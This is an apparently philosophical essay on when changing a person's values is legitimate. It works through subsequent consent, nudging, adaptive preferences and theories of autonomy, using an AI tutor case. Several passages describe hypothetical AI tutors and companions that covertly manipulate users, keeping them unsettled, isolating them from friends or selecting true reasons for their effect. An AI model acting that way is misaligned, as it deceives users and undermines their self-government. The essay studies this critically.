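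Howard therefore proposes consulting the attitudes a person would have in each of her possible futures. We can justify doing something to her if she would reasonably be glad we did it and would reasonably have regretted it if we hadn't. Treatment for Ana's panic would probably pass this test, because she would be glad of it if she had it, and if she didn't, she would still be panicking and wish she had. The test doesn't settle whether the philosophy lessons were justified, because Ana the teacher is glad she took them and Ana the contented lawyer would be glad she hadn't.

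Howard comes to the same conclusion about a deaf baby whose parents are considering cochlear implants, devices that stimulate the hearing nerve so that the child can perceive speech. The child would probably grow up to be glad of either decision, and reasonably so. One decision may still be better than the other, so the parents have to keep deliberating on other grounds.

Howard's proposal resembles Carroll and colleagues' rule that every possible self must do at least as well as it would if the AI did nothing. But their rule lets Ana the lawyer veto the lessons. Howard asks each self only about the course of action that produced her, so neither version of Ana can veto the other's life.

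### "As judged by themselves"

Officials face a similar problem when they influence what people choose. In their 2008 book *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that governments steer people by changing how they present choices, without removing any options. The aim was to make people better off, "as judged by themselves". *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) gives many examples in which this standard is easy to apply. In one, Luke has heart disease and wants to take his pills but forgets, so his doctor texts him reminders, which he welcomes. A habit coach that gets Ana to put her phone away may be similar, if she has been trying and failing to do so. In Sunstein's online survey of about 200 people, 70% agreed that they had a self-control problem.

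In other cases, a nudge creates the preference that people later use to judge it. Suppose a default puts a woman on a cheap health plan that covers little. She likes it and doesn't want to switch, but she would also have liked and kept an expensive plan that covered more if that had been the default. Sunstein accepts that her judgement can't settle which default to choose. It can rule out plans she would dislike, but he thinks officials choosing among the rest have to consider directly what would be good for her. He also admits that it isn't entirely comforting if a nudge wins approval by altering people's preferences, and recalls that *1984* ends with its hero loving Big Brother.

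Sunstein was answering the economist Robert Sugden, who had found two readings of the test in *Nudge*. On one, nudges help people with self-control problems they acknowledge. On the other, nudges satisfy latent preferences, which people supposedly have but which their mistakes hide. In *Better off, as judged by themselves*, Sugden (2017) argues that Thaler and Sunstein switch between the two, and that their book would have been less persuasive if they had kept to one. Ana's tutor could use the second reading to claim that she had wanted to teach all along.

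Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue in *As Judged by Themselves* that the test gives no single answer when a decision leads to a transformative experience, because people might be happy with their choices either way. They think direct criteria of welfare might settle such cases, despite serious questions about whether we can compare such different lives. In Ana's case, we would have to decide whether teaching is a better life than law, which we were supposed to avoid by relying on her own judgement.

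Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, tries to repair the test instead. A simple repair would be to ask people both before and after the nudge, and require approval each time. But he describes a man for whom this isn't enough. The man values two possible lives as follows:

| When he judges | Life without a child | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | 120 | 128 |
| After adopting | 8 | 12 |
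| After deciding not to adopt | 120 | 128 |

He prefers parenthood at every point, so he would approve of a nudge towards it both before and after. But if he adopts, he will live a life that he values at only 12, when he could have lived one that he valued at 120. Pettigrew thinks he would do better to stay childless and live with a slight regret. This is a problem for Howard's proposal too, since the man would be glad he adopted and would have regretted not adopting. (Howard could reply that the 12 and the 120 may not be comparable.)

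Pettigrew's solution is to ask at both times, but to answer with the weighted average of past, present and future selves that he recommends for personal decisions. Suppose the man gives his present self three-quarters of the weight and his future self a quarter:

$$\text{parent: } \tfrac34\times128+\tfrac14\times12=99 \qquad \text{childless: } \tfrac34\times120+\tfrac14\times120=120$$

The nudge fails, as Pettigrew wanted. But he applies the same weights to someone who now values childlessness at 12 and parenthood at 8, but would value parenthood at 128 after adopting. Parenthood then scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, against 12 for staying childless, so the government may nudge this person into a life he would currently rather not have. Pettigrew had used the same kind of case to show that the original test allowed too much. As in Ana's case, the result depends on how enthusiastic the later self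 becomes. If he would value parenthood at 20 instead of 128, it would score 11 and the nudge would fail.

Pettigrew admits that these weights are hard to discover and that many people have never set any. In that case, he would allow a nudge only if there were strong evidence that the person would have set weights that led them to approve at both times. Without this condition, a government could shape its citizens' ends and then cite their approval as justification. The citizens might sincerely endorse their new ends on reflection, which is all that some accounts of autonomy require. Pettigrew still objects to such shaping as an abuse of power, like party propaganda in schools, and suggests that the objection may apply to any actor with very significant power over someone's life. It might well apply to a company whose tutor spends an hour with Ana most evenings, and with millions of other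 people.

### Making the best of it

People can also approve of their lives because they have adjusted to having few options. The philosopher Jon Elster called preferences formed this way "adaptive". In his account, when a person's options shrink, she comes, without noticing, to prefer what is still available, like the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour.

Howard retells a story from the journalist A. J. Liebling about an old clown from the Fratellini family. The clown explained on French television that his father, "bless him", had broken his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically. The father might have predicted this gratitude, but that wouldn't have given him permission to break the boy's legs. Howard points out that doing so closed off many other lives, so the father couldn't know whether his son would truly value the walk or merely make the best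 of what was left. If the father had left the boy's legs alone, the son would also have been glad, and the father would have had no such reason to doubt it.

It matters whether Ana stopped wanting the partnership before or after she lost the chance of it. If she stopped wanting it and then resigned, she closed off that option herself, and her preference for teaching isn't adaptive in Elster's sense. But if she resigned on a bad night, found that the firm wouldn't take her back and only then came to see legal work as hollow, her contentment would look more like the fox's. The attention-seeking tutor could produce that kind of contentment without arguing against a legal career, by keeping her up so late that she lost her chance of promotion.

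But not every contented person is deceived. Many deaf adults are glad that their parents didn't try to cure their deafness. Harman believes that it is better to be able to hear, but she insists that their preference is perfectly reasonable, because deafness has shaped who they are. Howard doesn't share her belief that hearing is better. Being deaf makes some goals harder to reach, but it needn't remove them, and many of the hardships come from how other people treat deaf people. Dismissing these adults' gladness as sour grapes would mean ignoring the people who know most about being deaf.

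A critic who took contentment as proof of deception and discontent as proof of harm would condemn every change, however the person felt about it afterward. An outside cause isn't enough to discredit Ana's new values. As Howard notes, all our values have causes. If it were enough, it would also discredit her old ambition, especially if she got it from her parents.

### How much Ana's approval tells us

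What we can learn from someone's later opinion depends partly on what she thought before. The following table is an illustration.

| What she thought beforehand | She approves afterwards | She disapproves afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | Adds some information. Ana wanted relief from panic, got it and likes it, so it was probably what she hoped for. | Adds a lot. Something went wrong, or she misjudged what she wanted. |
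| No view | Adds little, unless she would have disliked the alternative. The woman with the health plan would have been content with either. | Adds a lot. The result doesn't suit her, although people often come to like whatever they get. |
| Against | Hard to interpret. She may have learned something, or the change may have replaced the standard she judges by. | Adds little. She didn't want it and still doesn't. |

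Ana judges the loss of her panic by much the same standard as before, so we can rely on her approval. But she had already asked for the treatment, so the therapist doesn't need her later approval as permission. Her move into teaching belongs in the bottom row, because she would have been against it in January. Her approval of that move is the tutor's main defence, but it is also the hardest kind to interpret.

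We can put numbers on this problem, again as an illustration with invented figures. Suppose that before hearing from Ana, we think it equally likely that she went through a good change and a manipulative one. Suppose also that 90% of people approve after a good change and 85% approve after a manipulative one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

$$P(\text{good}\mid\text{approves})=\frac{0.5\times0.90}{0.5\times0.90+0.5\times0.85}\approx0.51$$

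Her approval has moved us from 50% to about 51%. It would be much better evidence if manipulation usually left people unhappy:

| People who approve after a manipulative change | Chance the change was good if Ana approves | Chance the change was good if Ana disapproves |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 75% | 13% |
| 85% | 51% | 40% |
| 95% | 49% | 67% |

The approval rate after good changes is 90% in every row, so only the gap between the two rates matters. If 85% of people approve after manipulation, disapproval should change our view more than approval does, so the regret that Sharma and colleagues looked for can be informative when people express it. At 95%, manipulation wins approval more often than honest help does, and Ana's approval counts slightly against her tutor. This could happen if developers trained tutors to maximise their students' final approval, because an honest teacher sometimes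 leaves people dissatisfied.

Nobody knows the real percentages for AI tutors. To estimate them, researchers would need cases they knew to be manipulative without relying on what the students said. The Hong Kong experiment had such cases, and its participants liked the persuading chatbot about as much as the one that discussed pets. Liking a chatbot for five minutes is very different from approving of a change made over a year, but the result gives us no reason to expect manipulated students to approve much less often than others.

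### Better ways of asking

Approval would be better evidence if we asked for it in a way that made manipulated people less likely to give it. Telling Ana how the tutor chose her readings and what its training had rewarded might do this. We should then ask whether she approves of the tutor's methods as well as her new life. Pettigrew notes that someone can be glad of a choice without being glad that a nudge led her to it. Similarly, Howard describes a parent who gambles a child's college fund on slot machines and quadruples it. The child can enjoy the money and still think the parent was wrong to gamble. If telling students this information reduced approval among those who had been manipulated from 85% to 30%, and students of fair tutors approved as often as before, Ana's approval would raise the chance that the change was good to 75%.

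A few months away from the tutor would also help, since a passing enthusiasm, or approval that depended on the tutor's encouragement, might fade. But a lasting change would survive the break whether or not it came about fairly, and by then Ana's pupils and new colleagues would be influencing her too. It is also hard to know when to stop asking whether she approves. The philosopher Tziporah Kasachkoff wondered what a defender of subsequent consent should do about someone who is grateful for an intervention but later regrets it. Chwang replies that people also change their minds repeatedly before an intervention, and admits that neither version of the problem has an easy solution.

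Researchers could compare students like Ana with people who declined the lessons. If nine in ten people in each group are glad of their decision, the students' approval shows little more than that people tend to be glad of how their lives turned out. If most of those who declined wish they had accepted, the lessons pass a test like Howard's, but with real people instead of imagined selves. Randomly assigning some applicants to a long waiting list would be better still, because people who decline may have been more contented to begin with.

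Approval is also stronger evidence that the change was right if the person can go back. If the firm kept Ana's job open for a year and she never returned, we would have less reason to suspect that she approved of the change because she had no way back. Similarly, someone's approval of a memory implant is stronger evidence if they can switch it off and choose not to. But even if the firm offers Ana her old job, it can't give her back the ambition that made her want it.

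Disclosure, time away and the freedom to go back can all fail if the tutor has changed the standard Ana uses to judge it. Suppose she now believes that people think seriously only when they are in turmoil. She will then thank the tutor when she learns how it chose her readings, still be grateful after three months away, and not want her old job back.

Comparison with other people is more reliable, because the tutor never influenced those who declined the lessons. They can't tell us whether Ana is better off, but they can help to show whether her standard has changed. Researchers could describe a tutor that deliberately keeps its students unsettled, then ask Ana's fellow students and the people who declined what they think of it. If the students were much more forgiving, we would have reason to suspect that the lessons had produced the tolerance behind their approval. Philosophy might also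 have given them good reasons to be more forgiving, so we would have to look at what the tutor had taught them about keeping students unsettled.

Most changes probably don't go this far. Ana may have stopped caring about achievement but still hate being manipulated. In that case, telling her how the tutor worked is a real test, because she will judge its methods by a standard the lessons didn't change.

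## Which ways of changing a person leave them in charge of themselves?

Ana could still be wrong about her tutor's methods, even if the lessons never changed the standard she judges them by. To check her verdict, we need to know what makes a way of changing someone objectionable. Philosophers have mostly looked for the answer in theories of autonomy, or self-government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) divides the conditions they propose into competency conditions, which concern abilities such as reasoning and self-control, and authenticity conditions, which concern whether a person's motives are really her own. Ana can reason well after a year with either tutor, so if only one of them left her in charge of herself, the reason is probably how she got her new motives or how they fit with the rest of her.

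Most of these theories are procedural. They don't require an autonomous person to hold any particular values, so they don't require us to rank teaching against law.

### Wanting to be moved by a desire

In 1971 Harry Frankfurt argued that people differ from other animals because they can want to have different desires. Someone who craves a cigarette has a first-order desire, which is a desire to do something. If she wants to act on a different desire instead, she has what Frankfurt called a second-order volition. One of his examples is an addict who takes a drug but wants to act on his desire to stay off it. Nobody is forcing him, yet he isn't in charge, because he acts on a desire he doesn't want to act on.

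Frankfurt's view explains well how changing someone's desires can give her more control. If Ana hates reaching for her phone all evening, a coach who weakens the urge brings her behaviour into line with the desires she wants to have. We don't need to know where the urge came from, because Frankfurt thinks it matters only whether she identifies with it.

Critics replied that a hypnotist could interfere with Ana's second-order desires too, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* explains. If he made her want to teach and also want that desire to move her, she would pass Frankfurt's test. Checking her second-order desires against third-order ones doesn't help, because he could have planted those as well.

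Frankfurt answered that the checking can stop when a person commits herself wholeheartedly, with no reservations and no reason to keep deliberating. But a hypnotist could produce that kind of commitment. Good philosophy tutors often unsettle their students' commitments, and if two months of honest argument left Ana badly torn between law and teaching, she would count on this view as less autonomous than a hypnotised woman with no doubts. People who have inherited conflicting traditions may also be ambivalent all their lives, and it is hard to believe that they never govern themselves.

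Laura Ekstrom instead asks whether a preference fits the rest of a person's character, including their other preferences and what they accept as true. That character can change, but gradually, with the existing parts giving the person reasons for each new one. This makes a sudden conversion suspicious. But *The Desire Machine*, a paper on well-being, shows that a test of this kind can rule out too much. It describes a machine that makes people want whatever happens. Requiring new desires to grow coherently out of old ones would rule out the desires the machine creates, but it would also rule out an adult's desires, which hardly grow coherently out of those they had at five. The attention-seeking tutor's influence on Ana could also pass the test, because it took a year and the tutor could have appealed at every step to something she already accepted.

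In all these tests, Ana uses one part of her mind to check another. This works if an AI has changed only the part she is checking, as when an app gives her an urge she dislikes. But an AI tutor she talks to most evenings has many chances to shape the desires and beliefs she checks with as well, and if it does, the tests fail.

### Finding out where a desire came from

In *The Concept of Autonomy*, Gerald Dworkin (1981) kept Frankfurt's idea of identifying with one's motives but added that the way a person comes to identify with a motive must meet certain procedural constraints. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Dworkin denied that someone is autonomous if other people have decisively influenced this identification in certain ways.

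This rules out the hypnotist. But a teacher who shows a bored teenager what mathematics is about can also have a decisive influence, and so can a friend who talks someone out of a bad marriage. Dworkin therefore needs to specify which decisive influences are unacceptable, and that already requires knowing how Ana's two tutors differ.

John Christman lets each person decide which influences on her are acceptable. In his early work, someone is autonomous with respect to a desire only if she wouldn't have resisted the process that produced it, had she been paying attention and thinking reasonably clearly. This test doesn't require a list of forbidden influences, and different people can object to different things. Ana, for example, might accept a tutor that provokes her but refuse one that flatters her.

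However, people sometimes reject the process that gave them a desire but keep the desire. Suppose subliminal advertising makes a man want to give money to charity. When he learns about the advertising he is furious, but he thinks about what the charity does and decides to keep giving. It seems wrong to say the desire still isn't his.

Christman later changed the test to allow for this. We now imagine the person reflecting on the desire itself, in light of its history and in a variety of conditions, with nothing distorting her reflection. She is autonomous only if she wouldn't feel alienated from the desire, meaning that she could accept it as part of the story of her life.

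The man with the charity passes this test. But the test counts the history of a desire only if the person cares about it, and an AI can change whether they care. As with approval after the change, Ana could pass simply because the tutor had taught her to value turmoil. Christman would probably say the tutor has distorted her reflection, but we would again need to know which influences are acceptable before we could tell distortion from an ordinary change of mind.

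### Beth and Ann

Alfred Mele designed a case to show that no test of someone's present state is enough to tell whether they are in charge of themselves. Ann and Beth are both philosophers. Ann loves hard work and produces a lot, while Beth has many other interests and few publications. One night, brainwashers secretly give Beth all of Ann's values and remove any of her own that would compete with them. Beth wakes up with a passion for philosophy, reflects on it carefully and embraces it.

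Ann and Beth now pass or fail every test of their present values together, but most people feel that only Ann's devotion to work is her own. Mele explains this by saying that the brainwashers compelled Beth to have her new values. Roughly, someone is compelled to have a value if

1. she got it in a way that bypassed her capacities for controlling her own mental life,
2. she is practically unable to get rid of it,
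3. she didn't arrange the bypassing herself, and
4. she has no other attitudes, apart from ones she got in the same way, that would support it.

Under the third condition, Ana can ask for help that works on her indirectly, such as an app that makes her phone dull after 9 p.m. The fourth condition covers the man with the charity if he already cared about the people it helps.

But these conditions also describe childhood. Our parents and neighbours gave us values long before we could assess them, and many of us could not now give those values up. If that counts as compulsion, hardly anyone is autonomous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes an ideal of autonomy, which few people may reach, from the basic autonomy that makes someone responsible for her choices and protects her from paternalism. Any plausible account of basic autonomy has to count most adults as having it.

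Mele could reply that Beth already had working capacities that the brainwashers bypassed, whereas a small child has hardly any. This difference is real, but it can't be all that matters. If it were, parents would be allowed to do anything to a baby's future values as long as they started early enough.

We could instead accept that Beth governs herself after the brainwashing. Suppose she learns that she will be paralysed without an operation that will slightly reduce her intelligence. Before the brainwashing she would have accepted at once, but now she cares much more about thinking than about walking, and refuses. Her doctors would then have to respect her refusal, as they would respect Ann's.

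This seems right about the doctors. It also suggests that we have been confusing two questions, whether Beth is entitled to make her own decisions today and whether the brainwashers took something from her last night. Similarly, even if the tutor disempowered Ana during the year in which she decided to teach, the head of her school should treat the decision as her own, and her friends shouldn't try to deprogram her.

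Anyone who judges a change by its history has to say what counts as a normal history. "Normal" can't just mean usual. If every child grew up with an AI companion that had learned to keep them talking, that upbringing would be usual but might still be bad. "Normal" also can't mean free from influence, since nobody has grown up that way.

### Changing people who can't yet consent

Ana now has this problem with her own pupils. A six-year-old can't consent to learning to read, because she can't yet weigh how reading will change her. She can't refuse either, since the law requires her to have an education. Over the next ten years, her teachers will change her beliefs, desires and abilities far more than any tutor has changed Ana's. But without some education of this kind, she would never become able to consent to anything.

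So we can't require prior consent for every legitimate change. We also can't protect a child's judgement by leaving it alone, because it develops through other people's influence. A better standard is whether her upbringing enables her to question what it has taught her. We could also use this standard to decide what a historical theory should count as a normal history.

The distinction between teaching and indoctrination works in much the same way, and it helps to look at what pupils can do with a belief afterwards. A child may accept on her teacher's word that the Earth goes round the Sun. If her teacher taught her well, she can later ask how anyone knows, follow the evidence and change her mind if it points the other way, whereas an indoctrinated child treats the question itself as disloyal or dangerous. The distinction doesn't depend on whether the lessons are true, because a teacher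 can drill children in a true doctrine so that they never dare to question it. Nor does it depend on drill, which is how many children learn their times tables. A teacher's good intentions aren't enough either, since a sincere believer can indoctrinate a class while thinking she is opening their minds.

By this standard, the attention-seeking tutor has partly indoctrinated Ana if it has taught her to distrust anyone calm. She could still follow her old colleagues' arguments for returning to law, but she would dismiss those arguments because her colleagues were calm when they made them. The fair tutor may have changed her just as much while leaving her able to consider what they say.

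In a 1980 essay, the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future. Children can't yet exercise the right to choose a career or a religion, but adults can violate it in advance by removing the choice before the child grows up. Feinberg thought that parents must hold such rights in trust for their children. He discussed the Amish, a Christian community that lives largely by farming. In 1972 the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after eighth grade, at about fourteen. Feinberg worried that an education suited to only one way of life closes off the others before the child can consider them.

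No parent can keep every future open. Concert violinists usually have to start young, and the practice takes time that a child could have spent on something else. Growing up within a faith may also give a child an understanding that she couldn't get by briefly trying several. Feinberg's right to an open future is more plausible if it requires that a child have a reasonable range of lives open to her and the ability to choose among them, though people will disagree about what is reasonable.

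Ana is an adult, so she may close off her own options, and nobody holds them in trust for her. But the idea still applies to her tutor, which shouldn't close them off for her by leaving her unable to take the alternatives seriously.

### Answering for oneself

The theories so far concentrate on one person's mind and its history. Relational theories give more importance to the people around her. In the broad sense, they claim only that people need others to become autonomous, which hardly anyone now denies. Baumann (2008) points out that even accounts that ignore social conditions, such as Frankfurt's and Mele's, are compatible with this claim. The more distinctive relational claim is that a person's standing among others is part of what autonomy is.

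Paul Benson argues that an autonomous person has to trust her ability to make decisions enough to take responsibility for them. Andrea Westlund similarly asks whether the person is ready to answer for her commitments when others challenge them. A husband might gradually convince his wife that she is losing her mind. He hasn't given her any new desires, and she still reasons well, but she no longer thinks her decisions are worth defending, so she leaves them to him. Some cults also teach members that they aren't qualified to solve problems or make decisions for themselves.

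This idea explains what this woman has lost better than the other theories do. It also fits the users in Sharma and colleagues' study who handed their moral decisions to Claude, if they had stopped thinking of themselves as able to make moral judgements.

But someone can answer for herself fluently and still be under another's control. The attention-seeking tutor could give Ana confidence and a good reply to every objection, and she would answer her former colleagues' questions very well at dinner.

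Some relational theorists go further and hold that a person isn't autonomous while others severely restrict her choices, even if she chose the restriction. *Autonomy Agency and Responsibility* combines this kind of independence with the procedural kind. The usual counterexample is someone who joins a strict religious order after years of careful thought and promises to obey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that if we say she isn't autonomous, we may be reserving the word for ways of life we approve of. An AI that accepted the stricter theory might also treat restoring her autonomy as a justification for talking her out of her vows.

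### Ammann's criterion

In *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, Nora Ammann calls a change illegitimate when something significantly impedes a person's ability to determine it herself and correct its course, including by slowing, stopping or redirecting it.

She illustrates this with three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely and going to concerts, and could stop whenever he liked. Elsa joins a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love the music. Finley has no interest in jazz until a recommendation system keeps suggesting videos about it. Ammann considers Daniel's change legitimate and Elsa's illegitimate. Finley's is somewhere in between. Nobody coerced him, but he played little active part in the change, and the system may have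 been exploiting his weaknesses.

This test has an advantage over tests of present desires because it covers what the person could do throughout the change, not only what she thinks at the end. It also allows for degrees. But readers of the essay raised several difficult cases.

One reader began with the idea that a change is illegitimate if it comes from physically rearranging a person's brain. That fits heroin, but it would also condemn antidepressants. Requiring consent would allow antidepressants, but it leaves open whether the change is legitimate when a patient takes one willingly and a rare side effect transforms him. The same reader described a thought experiment in which Gandhi is offered a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1% more like a murderer. Each pill makes him more willing to take the next. He chooses every step and could stop at any point, yet he ends up as someone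 who would have horrified him at the start.

Another reader compared some changes to crossing a hanging bridge, where stopping halfway is dangerous. Some treatments may work only if the patient can't interrupt them. Such a change seems acceptable if she would endorse it both now and later with fuller knowledge, even though she can't adjust it along the way.

Ammann took the bridge example seriously, but she doubted that there is always a single better-informed self to consult, or that we could find out what that self would accept. She would rather miss some good changes than risk much worse ones. Her criterion would forbid pressing a button that made everyone on Earth peaceful, unless everyone could somehow back out.

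Her caution makes sense for an AI that talks to millions of people. In the bridge case, Ana could also decide beforehand that she didn't want to be able to stop, which would be a way of determining the change herself. Gandhi's pills are a more serious problem because each one changes his wish to stop, and the habit coach's small steps could change Ana's in the same way. Ammann's criterion therefore also needs some protection for the standards people use to decide when to stop.

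### What makes influence manipulative

Ammann worries that AI assistants will change people to make them easier to predict. An assistant that has to guess what someone wants for dinner will be right more often if she always wants a burger and fries, so it could improve its accuracy by narrowing her tastes, without any malice.

A researcher who commented on the essay thought this confused side effects with incentives to change people. If a system chooses one recommendation at a time and everyone's tastes become more alike, that is a side effect, much as television changed how people spent their evenings. A system that plans ahead, however, may have an incentive to change people. He added that even a company with entirely good intentions would have to specify which changes were legitimate. Ammann mostly agreed, but said that whether there is such an incentive depends on what we count as part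 of the system. A recommender that considers only the next click may belong to a company that profits from steering people and can plan ahead to do so.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), an earlier paper by Micah Carroll with different co-authors, uses this distinction as part of a fuller account. The paper describes manipulation in terms of four features:

- **Incentive:** the AI's training would reward it for having this effect on the person.
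- **Intent:** the AI acts as if it were choosing what to do because of the effect. This describes its behaviour and doesn't assume that it has a mind.
- **Covertness:** the person doesn't know that the AI is influencing her, or how.
- **Harm:** the influence leaves her worse off.

The attention-seeking tutor has the first three features, but whether it harmed Ana depends on which of her values we judge by. The definition Carroll and his co-authors propose is useful here because it relies on those three features and leaves out harm.

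An AI can change people without meeting the definition. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, chatbots told to recommend nothing still shifted people's priorities, and there is no sign that they were trying to. Influence can also override someone's judgement openly, as when a court forces a sex offender to take a drug that suppresses his desires. Covertness matters mostly because people can't do anything about influence they don't know about. If Ana had known about the tutor's aim in February, she could have resisted it, or thought it over and decided that she agreed.

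### Five kinds of help

The table applies the theories to five AI systems that Ana might use. The answers are rough, and the details of a real system could change them.

| What the AI does | Does she want these motives? (Frankfurt) | Would she accept them on learning how she got them? (Christman) | Did it bypass her judgement? (Dworkin, Mele) | Can she answer for herself? (relational theories) | Could she steer or stop it? (Ammann) |
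|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches mathematics by making her work out the answers | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, and she can check more for herself | Yes |
| Teaches philosophy by arguing several sides | Yes, perhaps after months of doubt | Probably | No | Yes, especially if she argues with other people too | Yes, though she can't foresee where it leads |
| Treats her panic with cognitive therapy | Yes | Yes | In part, at her request | Usually better than before | Yes, if she sets the goals |
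| Coaches her to use her phone less | Yes | Yes for the phone, unclear for her friendships | Often, at her request | Yes | Yes for her phone use, less so for effects nobody mentioned |
| Offers companionship while covertly discouraging her from seeing friends | Yes | Probably not, unless it has changed her standards | Yes | Less and less, as she loses people to answer to | No, because she doesn't know about it |

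Frankfurt's test gives the same result in every row, so it can't single out the companion as a threat to Ana. All the theories accept the mathematics tutor, although a tutor that just gave her the answers would weaken her competence rather than her authenticity.

Cognitive therapy combines two kinds of influence. The therapist uses Ana's judgement by getting her to test her beliefs, for instance by asking what happened the last time she missed a deadline. Repeatedly facing what she fears also makes her calmer, whatever she thinks about it. This second influence bypasses her judgement, but it is acceptable under Mele's condition because she arranged it herself, by asking for it with a rough understanding of how it works.

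Ana asked the habit coach for prompts that make her put her phone down without thinking. That request doesn't cover a change in which friends she sees, even if the same prompts cause it.

### An AI that tells her only true things

Imagine a third tutor that never lies, flatters or threatens. Every reason it gives Ana is true and relevant to her decision. But it chooses which reasons to give, and it argues far better than she can.

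This tutor can pass every test in the table. Ana wants the motives she ends up with. She may well accept how she got them, because the reasons still seem good when she reconsiders them. The tutor didn't bypass her judgement, because she could assess everything it used to influence her. She can answer for her decision, though mostly with arguments the tutor supplied. She was free to stop at any time.

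We can see how much selection alone can do with some invented figures. Suppose there are ten reasons for Ana to leave the law and ten to stay, all independent and equally strong. Each reason to leave multiplies the odds she gives to leaving being right by 1.5, and each reason to stay divides them by 1.5. If she knew all twenty, the odds would be even. But if the tutor gives her five reasons to leave and none to stay, she gets

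$$1.5^5 \approx 7.6 \text{ to } 1, \text{ or about } 88\%$$

A friend could correct this by telling Ana to hear the other side. Knowing how the tutor chose the reasons could also correct it. If Ana knew that the tutor had looked only for reasons to leave, the five reasons should hardly change her mind, because the tutor would have found five whether or not leaving was right.

The difference in skill is harder to correct. Suppose the tutor gives her all twenty reasons but presents the reasons to leave so vividly that each one doubles the odds, while each reason to stay still only divides them by 1.5. She ends up at

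$$\left(\frac{2}{1.5}\right)^{10} \approx 17.8 \text{ to } 1, \text{ or about } 95\%$$

Nothing is missing from the list this time, and she could read it aloud to a friend without either of them noticing a problem.

Some people would reply that this is just persuasion. All teachers select what to present, and a doctor describing a treatment has to decide what to mention. We don't expect doctors to be neutral about values either. If a patient refuses a life-saving injection because it will sting, her doctor should argue with her as well as he can. We usually respect someone's judgement by giving her true reasons and letting her decide, and it would be odd if doing this very well were disrespectful.

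That is a good defence of selecting reasons, but it doesn't cover every way of selecting them. The doctor mentions the risk of death because it matters most to the decision. If he knew that the patient cared a lot about her sister's opinion, and told her only that her sister was in favour, he would be choosing the reason most likely to move her instead of the one that mattered most. Some philosophers define manipulation as influence that fails to track reasons. On this view, a tutor can manipulate Ana with true statements if it chooses them for their effect on her rather than for how much they bear on her question. As with the teacher who assigns an unsettling book, we could ask whether the tutor would have chosen the same statements if they had the opposite effect.

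Breach of trust may explain what is wrong here better than lost autonomy does. Patricia Greenspan finds both ideas in philosophers' writing on manipulation and thinks they support each other. Ana relied on the tutor to tell her what mattered, but it acted as an advocate. It is acceptable for a barrister to give only one side because the court knows her role and the other side has a barrister too. Ana could similarly ask a second AI, from a different company, to argue for staying. But a tutor that openly called itself an advocate wouldn't have broken her trust, and if no second AI could match it, it might still have decided the matter for her.

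*Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* gives a more sceptical answer. It argues that people's goals are partly undetermined and easy to manipulate, so it may be very hard to find a principled line between counselling someone and manipulating her. This could well be true of the line's exact position, but we can still tell which side some cases are on. A tutor is manipulating Ana if it picks true facts in order to keep her in a crisis, but not if it gives her the strongest considerations it can find against its own view.

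The hardest case to classify is a tutor that is honest and impartial but argues much better than Ana does. It isn't trying to steer her toward any view, but she can't find the mistakes in its arguments, and as Armstrong's valet showed, even the order in which it teaches could affect what she comes to value. Some people would say she no longer decides anything, because she will accept whatever the tutor happens to believe.

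This seems too pessimistic if she can refuse to be convinced. People often lose an argument to someone cleverer and reasonably keep their own view, at least until they have thought it over and asked someone else. A person who can say "I can't answer that, but I'm not going to resign over it" is still using her own judgement. The tutor can make this easier by saying which of its arguments other experts reject, presenting the other side with as much skill, and leaving time between an argument and a decision. It can also teach her to argue better, so that she depends less on its restraint.

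## Is enhancing someone's mind different from teaching or persuading them?

Many people feel that enhancing a mind is a different kind of act from teaching it, because a drug or an implant works without an argument that the person could resist. When a tutor makes an argument to Ana, even a very good one, she can resist it, ask for time or discuss it with a friend.

Anything Ana learns changes her brain, just as enhancement does, so the difference lies in how the change happens. A lesson gives her something to understand, and its effect depends on what she makes of it. An electric current acts on her brain directly, whether or not she knows anything about it.

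Direct changes to someone's mind often worry us for other reasons, since they can be fast, permanent or made without consent. To find out whether directness itself matters, we need cases where a change is direct but has none of these features, or has them without being direct.

| What changes her | Does it work through her understanding? | How fast? | Can she undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy lessons | Yes | Over months | Hardly, since she can't unlearn an argument |
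| A short-acting stimulant | No | Within hours | Mostly, by not taking the next pill |
| Deep brain stimulation | No | Within minutes or hours | Mostly, by having the current switched off |
| Brain surgery for a mental disorder | No | At once | No |

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons place electrodes in the brain and connect them to a battery-powered stimulator in the chest. Doctors use it mainly for Parkinson's disease and other movement disorders. Meier and D'Sa (2025) explain in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* that most of its effects on the mind fade within a few hours of switching it off, although scarring remains and years of use may leave lasting changes. So the effects of stimulating Ana's brain could be easier to reverse than those of teaching her about Aristotle.

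Now suppose that a drug and a course of lessons each slowly weaken Ana's wish to be a partner, that she agreed to both, and that she could reverse both. The lessons still differ from the drug because they leave her attitude dependent on reasons she can check. If they moved her by showing that the partners are miserable, and she later learns that they are happy, her ambition may come back. Learning this would not change the drug's effect, which depends on the dose. I think this difference matters morally, because people govern themselves partly by finding and correcting their own mistakes.

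But this is a much stronger objection to directly changing beliefs, preferences and values than to directly changing capacities. Nobody needs a reason to remember where she left her keys. A pill that helps Ana concentrate doesn't decide anything she should have thought through herself, and it may help her think. A direct treatment can even make someone more responsive to reasons, as when an antidepressant lets a patient take good news seriously. However, interventions can affect more than they target, and a device meant to improve someone's movement can damage their judgement.

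### The Dutch patient

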